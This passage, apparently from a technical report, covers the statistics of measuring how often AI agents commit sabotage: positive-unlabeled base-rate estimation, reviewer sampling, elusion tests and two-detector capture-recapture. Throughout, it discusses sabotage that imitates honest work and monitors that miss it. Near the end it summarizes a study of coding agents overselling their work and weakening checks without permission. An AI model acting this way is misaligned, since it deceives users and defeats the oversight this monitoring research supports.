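| Separable classes | No benign transcript has features that a bad one could have | All sabotage differs recognizably from all honest work |
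| Anchor set | Some region contains bad transcripts and no benign ones | At least one kind of sabotage never looks like honest work |
| Irreducibility | In some regions, the benign share divided by the bad share is as close to zero as one likes | Some sabotage is almost certain to be sabotage, given its features |

If every transcript in an anchor set is bad, the set's share of all traffic is exactly π times its share of the bad transcripts, so dividing the first share by the second gives π. Bekker and Davis define an anchor set by fixing the values of some features. They also list an intermediate version, in which any function of the features can pick out the region.

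Irreducibility can hold without an anchor set. Suppose a detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with the bad transcripts centered higher. Benign transcripts occur at every score, but they become rarer relative to bad ones as the score rises. The ratio of the unlabeled density to the bad density therefore approaches π, the true rate of misbehavior, without reaching it. Yao and colleagues note that under irreducibility alone, estimates of π may converge arbitrarily slowly.

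*Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) notes that irreducibility is still the usual assumption in this field. Yao and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to check because checking it requires a sample of the benign class.

### When sabotage imitates legitimate work

Separability is implausible for AI sabotage, since even honest agents in the BashArena tests sometimes turned off the firewall. If the company assumed separability, it would count these honest cases as sabotage and overestimate how common sabotage is.

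It is more plausible that an anchor set exists, since that requires only one kind of behavior that is never innocent. The best candidate is probably an agent writing down a plan to harm its user and then carrying it out. But even this can be innocent, because some users ask for fiction and some developers have their own agents act out an attack.

When sabotage is rare, even a few harmless transcripts that look like sabotage can spoil the estimate. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and 1% of sabotage transcripts include a written confession. A million transcripts then contain one real confession. If they also contain one role-play that looks the same, a transcript with an apparent confession has only a 50% chance of being sabotage, and the estimated base rate is double the true one.

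*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) restates irreducibility in a form that is easier to judge. The highest probability of being bad for any kind of transcript is π divided by the lowest ceiling, and irreducibility holds only if this probability is 100%. If π is 1 in 10,000 and the lowest ceiling is 1 in 2,000, the highest probability is 20%, so four out of five of even the most suspicious transcripts are benign. At this base rate, for a kind of transcript to have a 99% probability of being bad, it would have to be about 990,000 times as common among bad transcripts as among benign ones.

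Zhu and colleagues give examples from other fields in which irreducibility fails. A radiation detector used to find cesium also picks up background radiation, which usually covers all the energies that cesium emits and more. A shop that knows only a few facts about its customers can't be certain that any of them will buy a product. Sabotage has both problems, because ordinary traffic includes legitimate examples of nearly everything a saboteur might do, and the transcript often leaves the agent's intent uncertain. When irreducibility fails, the estimate is too high, and for rare misbehavior the error can be many times the true rate. In the example with a ceiling of 1 in 2,000, g is only 0.04%, but the estimate is five times too high.

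A failure of SCAR can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose the anchor set consists of transcripts in which the agent states its plan. The agent does so in half of the red-team transcripts, because the red team told its agents what to do, but in only 5% of real sabotage. If a million transcripts of traffic include 100 acts of sabotage, the agent states its plan in 5 of them. Dividing 5 in a million by one half gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. A company that doubts both SCAR and irreducibility therefore can't treat its estimate as an upper or lower limit.

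### How two estimators work

AlphaMax, the method in the first 2016 paper by Jain and colleagues, looks for the ceiling by trying many base rates:

1. Train a classifier to separate confirmed positives from unlabeled cases, and replace each case with its score. An ideal classifier leaves the lowest ceiling unchanged.
2. For each candidate base rate, such as 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, find the benign distribution that makes the observed scores most likely, and record how likely they are.
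3. Plot this likelihood against the base rate. The curve should be flat up to the ceiling and then fall. Report the base rate where the slope changes most.

*Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) calls this point the "knee" of the curve. The flat part shows the identification problem, because the data give no reason to prefer any base rate on it. AlphaMax picks the right-hand end because it makes the two classes as different as possible, which is a convention rather than something learned from the data.

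The lowest candidate in this example, 1%, is twenty times the company's cap from detector B. The company could use a finer grid, but it would then have to find a bend in a curve that is almost the same whether the base rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2,000.

Garg and colleagues' method, Best Bin Estimation, trains a similar classifier, then computes q/r at each possible threshold on held-out data by dividing the share of unlabeled cases above the threshold by the share of positives above it. It adds a margin for sampling error to each ratio, picks the threshold with the smallest total, and reports that threshold's ratio without the margin.

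The method needs a threshold above which there are positives but no negatives. Garg and colleagues call the examples above it a pure positive bin. If some negatives also score above the threshold, the estimate is too high by (1 − π) × f / r, where π is the base rate and f and r are the false-positive rate and recall at that threshold. For detector A at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this error is about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the base rate.

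The margin also causes trouble when there are few positives. Suppose that lowering A's threshold until it flags all 200 red-team transcripts would raise its flag rate from 0.1% to 1%. At 95% confidence, the method's margin is about 11.8 percentage points at the old threshold and 10.6 at the new one, almost entirely because there are only 200 positives. Adding these margins to the base-rate estimates of 0.11% and 1% gives totals of 11.9% and 11.6%. The method selects the new threshold because its total is lower, and reports a base rate of 1%, even though the old threshold had already shown that the base rate is at most 0.11%.

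Garg and colleagues designed the method for data in which positives are much more common. In their main tests, half of the unlabeled cases were positive. Their extended version alternates between estimating the base rate and retraining the classifier without the unlabeled cases most likely to be positive. On film reviews, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That error is small when the true rate is 50%, but it is 80 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

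### What regrouping changes

Yao and colleagues try to reduce the error that arises when irreducibility fails. Their method, regrouping, copies the unlabeled cases that look most like confirmed positives into the positive sample, then runs an existing estimator such as AlphaMax. The copying in effect widens the definition of "positive" to include the benign cases most like the confirmed positives. The remaining benign cases no longer contain the new positive class, so irreducibility holds for the new problem.

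Even in the ideal version, the answer to the new problem is still higher than π, by (1 − π) times the share of benign cases that moved. Yao and colleagues prove that this error is smaller than the original one if that share is less than g. But choosing the cases in the ideal way requires knowing the benign distribution, so in practice they copy the 10% of the unlabeled sample that looks most positive.

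Regrouping lowered AlphaMax's average error from 0.116 to 0.100 across nine real datasets. On the Bank dataset, it raised the error at all three sample sizes, for example from 0.117 to 0.167. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the practical version of regrouping underestimates the base rate when irreducibility holds, so a user who can't check irreducibility doesn't know whether it will help.

The 10% rule would work very badly for the company. Yao and colleagues used positive and unlabeled samples of equal size, but the company has 200 positives and a million unlabeled transcripts. Under the rule, it would add 100,000 of the unlabeled transcripts to its 200 confirmed cases. If these included all 400 that B flags, B would flag 0.04% of the traffic and about 0.56% of the new positive sample. The ceiling from B would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 14.

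Zhu and colleagues correct the error with outside information instead. If the highest probability of being bad within some region is known, multiplying it by the smallest ratio in that region gives π exactly. Knowing only an upper limit on that probability can still reduce the error and never increases it. In a simulated search for cesium, their correction cut the average error of one estimator, DEDPUL, from 0.045 to 0.013, while regrouping raised it to 0.117. They got the outside information from established methods for estimating background radiation. To do the same for AI sabotage, we would need to know something about how often the most suspicious transcripts are innocent, and PU data don't contain that information.

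### Estimation errors on the Bank data

Jain and colleagues found that correcting the AUC with an estimated base rate made it less accurate on the Bank dataset. The average error was 0.115 with one method and 0.042 with no correction.

Part of the trouble was that Jain and colleagues estimated both the base rate and the share of labeled positives that were really positive. All the labels were correct, but the method didn't assume so. The correction depends on the difference between the two quantities, and the estimate of that difference was off by 0.238 on average. If the estimate is too low by that much, the correction raises the measured AUC of 0.842 to 1.01, which they cut off at 1. The true AUC was 0.884, so the error is 0.116. This nearly matches the reported 0.115, so the corrected AUC was probably 1 in almost every run.

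In the paper on noisy positives, Jain and colleagues compare four estimators of the base rate. On the Bank dataset, the estimators' average errors were 0.037, 0.070, 0.163 and 0.241. Even the best would typically give about 6% or 13% instead of the true 9.5%. Estimated precision is proportional to the estimated base rate, so it would also be off by nearly 40%.

Rarity alone doesn't explain these errors. On Landsat, a dataset of satellite images with 9.3% positives, the best error was 0.007. The difference is probably due to overlap between positives and negatives, since a classifier separated labeled from unlabeled cases much better on Landsat (AUC 0.933) than on Bank (0.842). *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also describes the problem as harder when positives are both scarce and hard to distinguish from negatives. Sabotage that imitates honest work is also hard to distinguish,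 and it is far rarer than the positives in Bank.

All twelve datasets in the comparison had at least 8.6% positives. With correct labels, the smallest average error any method achieved on any of them was 0.006, which is twelve times the highest base rate consistent with detector B's counts.

### A base rate of 1 in 100,000

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the company's million transcripts contain about 10 acts of sabotage. Suppose everything else is as favorable as possible, so SCAR holds and the company knows of an anchor set that contains half of all sabotage and no benign transcripts. The company would expect to find 5 transcripts there and double that to get the correct total of 10. But a count of 5 has a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the estimate would range from about 3 to 23 acts, or from roughly 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 43,000.

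If the anchor set contained only a tenth of all sabotage, the company would find one sabotage transcript in it on average. It would have a 37% chance of finding none, and would then estimate a base rate of zero.

The region also has to contain almost no benign transcripts. If it held half of all sabotage, 5 benign transcripts in the million would double the estimate. To keep the error below that, fewer than 1 in 200,000 benign transcripts could fall in the region. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 confirmed benign transcripts, with none in the region, and a company with that many benign labels would have little need for PU methods.

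Ordinary detectors are far less pure than this. At this base rate, about 8 of B's 400 flags would be correct. Chance alone makes a count of 400 vary by about 40 in either direction, so the 8 correct flags would not noticeably change the total.

Garg and colleagues' formula for sampling error covers all thresholds at once and gives an even wider margin. With 200 positives, a million unlabeled transcripts and a recall of 80%, the estimated ratio could be off by about 0.19 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is 190 times the base rate of 1 in 100,000, and reducing the error to the base rate would take tens of billions of transcripts. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so the typical error would be smaller.

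Newer methods don't remove these limits. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data Through the Lens of Kernel Embedding*, estimate a population's base rate when it may differ from the base rate in the population that supplied the labeled data, and give an error bound that users can calculate. For misbehavior this rare, the bound is likely to be more informative than the estimate. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a technique that penalizes impossible mixtures to keep estimates from being too high. The technique can't help when benign transcripts look exactly like sabotage, because lower and higher base rates then fit the data equally well.

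The same paper recommends first testing whether a class is detectable, using detectors set to false-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. If the resulting lower limit on the base rate is zero at all three, the paper recommends setting the base rate to zero from then on. Sabotage at 1 in 100,000 would almost always fail this test, since even at the 1% setting, a detector that caught every act would add only 10 correct flags to about 10,000 false alarms. Setting its base rate to zero would be a mistake, because even if the company found no transcripts in a region that contains half of all sabotage, the 95% upper limit would still be about 6 acts in the million.

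## How much a small number of human-reviewed transcripts adds

Positive-unlabeled data don't determine the base rate, so they don't determine precision either. A company can learn more by paying people to read some of its traffic. Reading 100 transcripts considerably narrows the range of plausible values for precision, but even reading thousands may leave recall almost entirely uncertain.

### Precision from 100 flagged transcripts

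Suppose reviewers read a random 100 of the 1,000 transcripts that detector A flagged and find that 9 are sabotage. Precision is then about 9%, which implies about 90 real cases among the flags. This estimate requires only a random sample and reviewers who judge correctly, without red-team transcripts, the SCAR assumption or a base rate. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 16%, or 48 to 162 real cases, whereas the PU data allowed any precision from 0% to 45%. Reading all 1,000 flagged transcripts would remove the sampling error.

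Social media companies have the same problem, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. They call precision statistically simple to estimate, since people only have to label a random sample of the posts that the system removed. To estimate recall, people also have to find violations among the posts it left up, where they are rare.

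### Why recall takes so many more

To measure A's recall, the company also needs to know how many cases A missed among the 999,000 unflagged transcripts. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of those transcripts and find no sabotage.

If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance that n random ones are all benign is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After n clean readings, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that

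p ≤ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000, up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts could be bad, or about 3,000 missed cases. A's recall could then be as low as 90 out of 3,090, about 3%.

Here is how the limit improves with more readings, if all of them are clean and A caught exactly 90 cases:

| Clean readings | Most cases A could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
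|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 23% |
| 33,000 | 90 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 75% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 90% |

(The last row also takes into account that the sample is a quarter of all the unflagged transcripts.)

If each transcript took 90 minutes to read, as in the sabotage experiment, reading 33,000 would take about 25 years of full-time work. Finding even one act of sabotage among them would also weaken the result, because A could then have missed about 140 cases and its recall could be as low as 39%.

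The usual estimate of recall hides this uncertainty. If reviewers read 1,000 transcripts and find no missed cases, it puts A's recall at 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this rewards evaluators for taking smaller samples, which are less likely to turn up a miss. The estimate can be too high on average even when samples contain misses. In Webber's example, a search retrieves 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. If evaluators read 100 of the 2,000 retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 others, their estimates average 31%.

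Measuring recall takes far fewer labels when misses are common. Wei and colleagues tested a keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter caught a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. By the standard formula, labeling a random sample of about 2,200 comments that the filter let through, about 90 of them toxic, is enough to estimate the toxic share to within a fifth of its value. If detector A missed only 10 acts of sabotage, reviewers would have to read about nine-tenths of the unflagged transcripts to estimate the number of misses that closely.

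### Reading more of the high-scoring transcripts

Reviewers are more likely to find cases the detector missed if they read more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold. The company sorts the unflagged transcripts into bands by score and samples the higher bands more heavily. It then weights each case by one over its chance of being read, as with known labeling propensities.

Because people still make the judgments, the weighted estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, though it then needs more labels to be equally precise. In Wei and colleagues' simulations, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Using more bands did not help when toxic comments were rarer, because each band then had too few labels to show where reviewers should concentrate.

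*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) also samples suspicious cases more heavily within each band, to estimate a classifier's error rate. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, this method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about one-ninth that of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. Adding bands made it better than random sampling.

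These gains depend on the missed cases having high scores. Suppose the company's reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 1,000 of the other 989,000, and find that all 2,000 are benign. By the rule of three, A missed at most 30 cases among the 10,000, but it could still have missed nearly 3,000 among the rest. The company can ignore the lower-scoring transcripts only if it assumes that sabotage rarely scores that low, which is false for any sabotage that A doesn't respond to at all.

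An estimate that is right on average over many samples can still be far off in the one sample a company takes. If the low band contains 30 acts of sabotage, reviewing 1,000 transcripts from it has about a 3% chance of finding any of them. The estimate for that band will therefore usually be zero, but any case reviewers do find will count as 989. Sorting transcripts by the scores of a different kind of detector can help, but only if that detector responds to some of the sabotage that A misses.

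### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers who search millions of documents for a lawsuit have to show that they did not miss too many relevant ones. One common check is the elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and report what share is relevant.

Special master Philip Favro's order in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023) shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. Deal Genius had redone part of its email search and handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had discarded and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That is far below 2%, which Favro mentions as an example of a benchmark that parties might agree on. But at that rate, the discarded documents would include about 490 relevant ones, nine times as many as the company had just handed over. Because the sample contained only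 two relevant documents, the 95% interval for that estimate is wide, from about 60 to 1,800.

Favro notes that further searches may make sense despite a low elusion rate if the discarded pile is large and relevant documents are rare. One extra search term had already found 28 more documents, all relevant, and he ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another.

If detector A had missed 3,000 cases, its recall would be 3%, but its elusion rate would be only 0.3%. Sabotage is rarer still, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector that never flagged anything would have an elusion rate of 0.01%. A company should therefore convert the elusion rate into a number of missed cases and compare that with the number caught.

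Lawyers often justify a sample's size by its margin of error. Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that samples of 385 and 2,400 documents estimate recall much less accurately than their advertised margins of 5 and 2 percentage points. Deal Genius's sample had about 2,400 documents, and 2% of its discarded pile would be nearly 12,000 documents.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted or rejected. For the company, this means rechecking some of the flagged transcripts that its reviewers dismissed, since any sabotage among them is also a miss.

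### Estimating the total from two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a later catch are marked. The company can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two detectors. Suppose reviewers read every transcript that detector A or a second detector flagged. They confirm 90 cases from A and 60 from the second detector, and both totals include the 45 cases that both detectors found.

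A found 45 of the other detector's 60 cases, or 75%. If A also finds 75% of all cases, its 90 cases imply a total of

90 × 60 / 45 = 120

The two detectors together found 105 different cases, so both missed about 15. Nobody had to read an unflagged transcript to get this estimate.

The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to catch the cases the other detector caught than the cases it missed. This is the same as treating the other detector's 60 cases as labeled positives and assuming zero covariance between labeling and detection. In practice, blatant sabotage is easier for both detectors to find, so their overlap is larger than it would be under this assumption. The estimated total is then too low and the estimated recall too high.

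Suppose there are really 200 acts of sabotage, 80 of which neither detector can find. Among the other 120, A finds 75% and the other detector finds 50%, independently. The expected counts are again 90 found by A, 60 found by the other detector, and 45 found by both. The company would estimate A's recall at 75%, but its true recall is 45%.

The sampling error does not reflect this. With these counts, a 95% interval for the total runs from about 108 to 132, well short of 200. The formula can also overestimate the total if the detectors specialize in different kinds of sabotage. With an overlap of only 10 cases, it would give 540.

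When both detectors are language models reading the same text, they are more likely to share blind spots than to specialize in different cases. The company should then treat 120 as a probable minimum for the number of cases and 75% as a probable maximum for A's recall. Pairing a text monitor with a probe or with staff reports makes the independence assumption more plausible, although staff, like the monitor, notice blatant cases more easily.

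### What zero confirmed cases implies

Sometimes a company scans all its traffic, reads every flag and confirms no sabotage at all. If it scanned n transcripts, the expected number of confirmed cases is n × π × r, where r is now the recall of the whole process, including the reviewers. By the same reasoning as before, finding none implies with 95% confidence that

π ≤ 3 / (n × r)

For a million transcripts, the limit depends on the recall as follows:

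| Recall on real sabotage | Most acts of sabotage in the million | Highest base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Unknown | No limit | No limit |

Scanning more transcripts lowers the limit in every row except the last. The absence of highest-severity alerts from OpenAI's monitor is therefore evidence only against the kinds of scheming the monitor can detect. Using recall measured on red-team transcripts in the formula again requires assuming that real sabotage resembles staged sabotage.

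### When reviewers are wrong

All these methods treat the reviewers' judgments as correct, but reviewers disagree a great deal even in legal review, where the question is usually simpler than whether an agent meant to do harm. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. Junior lawyers had coded all of them, and an expert independently coded a random 1,000. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers accepted.

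Such disagreements also change the measured recall. Measured against the expert's judgments, an AI review tool had a recall of 88% when it made the final decision, but 59.5% when the junior lawyers had to approve its choices. The expert's judgments aren't a perfect standard either. Cormack and Grossman cite a case in which one expert coded the same documents twice. Of the documents he accepted at least once, he accepted only 60% to 81% both times, depending on the question.

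Reviewers who mistake benign transcripts for sabotage inflate the measured precision. In the sabotage experiment, auditors caught 51% of sabotage and wrongly accused 31% of benign transcripts. If the company's reviewers had the same error rates, they would call about 33 of the 100 flagged transcripts sabotage when only 9 were. The company would then report a precision of about 33% instead of 9%.

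Even a tiny rate of false accusations by reviewers can make the recall estimate much too low. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 benign transcripts sabotage. They would report 33 false cases among 33,000 unflagged transcripts, and the company would extrapolate to nearly 1,000 misses and estimate recall at 8%. Fixing this takes little work, because a more careful team can reread the 33 transcripts.

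Overlooked sabotage is harder to correct for, because it could be in any transcript that reviewers passed. If reviewers miss the same share of sabotage in flagged and unflagged transcripts, the errors cancel out in the recall estimate. But sabotage the detector missed is probably subtler than sabotage it caught. If reviewers recognize all of the flagged cases but only half of the unflagged ones, they must read about 66,000 unflagged transcripts without finding sabotage, instead of 33,000, to show that recall is at least 50%. If they can't recognize any of the unflagged cases, reading more transcripts can't show this.

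Reviewers may also be swayed by knowing which transcripts the detector flagged. Grossman and Cormack compare them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people who knew the answers. They argue that nobody can bound the resulting error. The company should therefore hide the scores from reviewers and mix flagged with unflagged transcripts. It can also slip in red-team transcripts and their matched benign counterparts to measure reviewers' false positive and false negative rates, at least on staged cases.

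### A study of 8,600 coding-agent sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a language-model judge to check about 8,600 real sessions, drawn from the public SWE-chat dataset and the lab's own work, for two behaviors. "Overselling" means presenting the work to the user as better than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the work without permission. The judge rated a case severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

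| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The researchers focused mostly on preventing false positives among the severe cases. They ran the judge, Claude Opus 5, on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases it called severe and rewrote its instructions. They also compared its verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

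The human review mainly checks precision. Transluce gives no figure for the judge's recall, but the study suggests that the judge misses cases. The judge is instructed not to call a case severe without strong evidence in the transcript. The researchers also found lies by omission hard to detect, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that isn't there.

If 90% of the judge's severe verdicts on monitor evasion were right and the judge found 60% of the severe cases, the true rate in the public sessions would be about 2.9% instead of 1.9%, by the earlier formula for precision.

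Measuring recall on the public sessions would take fairly few human readings. The judge found about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in them, leaving about 4,900 other sessions. If all 95 are correct, having people read about 155 of the others and find no severe cases would show that recall is at least 50%. The running example needs 33,000 such readings because positives are rarer there, at 1 in 10,000 rather than about 1 in 50.

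The 0.0% for Transluce's own sessions is rounded, so it could mean zero cases or one. If there were none, the true rate is at most 0.08% with a perfect judge and 0.16% with a judge whose recall is 50%. Both limits are well below the public rate, but they don't show that Transluce's agents were better behaved, because many coding sessions involve no review that an agent could evade. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in the public data, possibly because their projects had explicit review rules. The 1.9% rate could therefore be quite different for another group of users, and an interval that treats the sessions as independent would be too narrow.

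### The value of known negatives

Most transcripts that people review are benign, so review mainly produces known negatives. Claesen and colleagues found that known negatives add little. On the forest-cover data, where half the cases were positive, labeling some of the negatives narrowed their bounds only slightly. They got a similar result with 2,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. When 10% of the positives had labels, labeling up to 80% of the negatives barely changed the bounds on AUC, while labeling more positives helped considerably.

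Known negatives added little here because the researchers started with a roughly correct estimate of the share of positives among the unlabeled cases and estimated recall from the known positives. The company doesn't know that share, and known negatives can help bound it if reviewers chose the transcripts at random. Labeling 33,000 obviously harmless transcripts would be almost useless, because the other 967,000 could contain as much sabotage as before.

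It also matters whether the negatives come from benign traffic in general or from flagged transcripts. Suppose the company has 33,000 known benign transcripts, drawn at random from its benign traffic, and A flags 30 of them. The 95% interval for A's false-positive rate is about 0.06% to 0.13%. Given the flag rate of 0.1%, A's precision could be anywhere from 0% to 39%. Reading 100 flagged transcripts and finding 91 benign narrows that range to between 5% and 16%.
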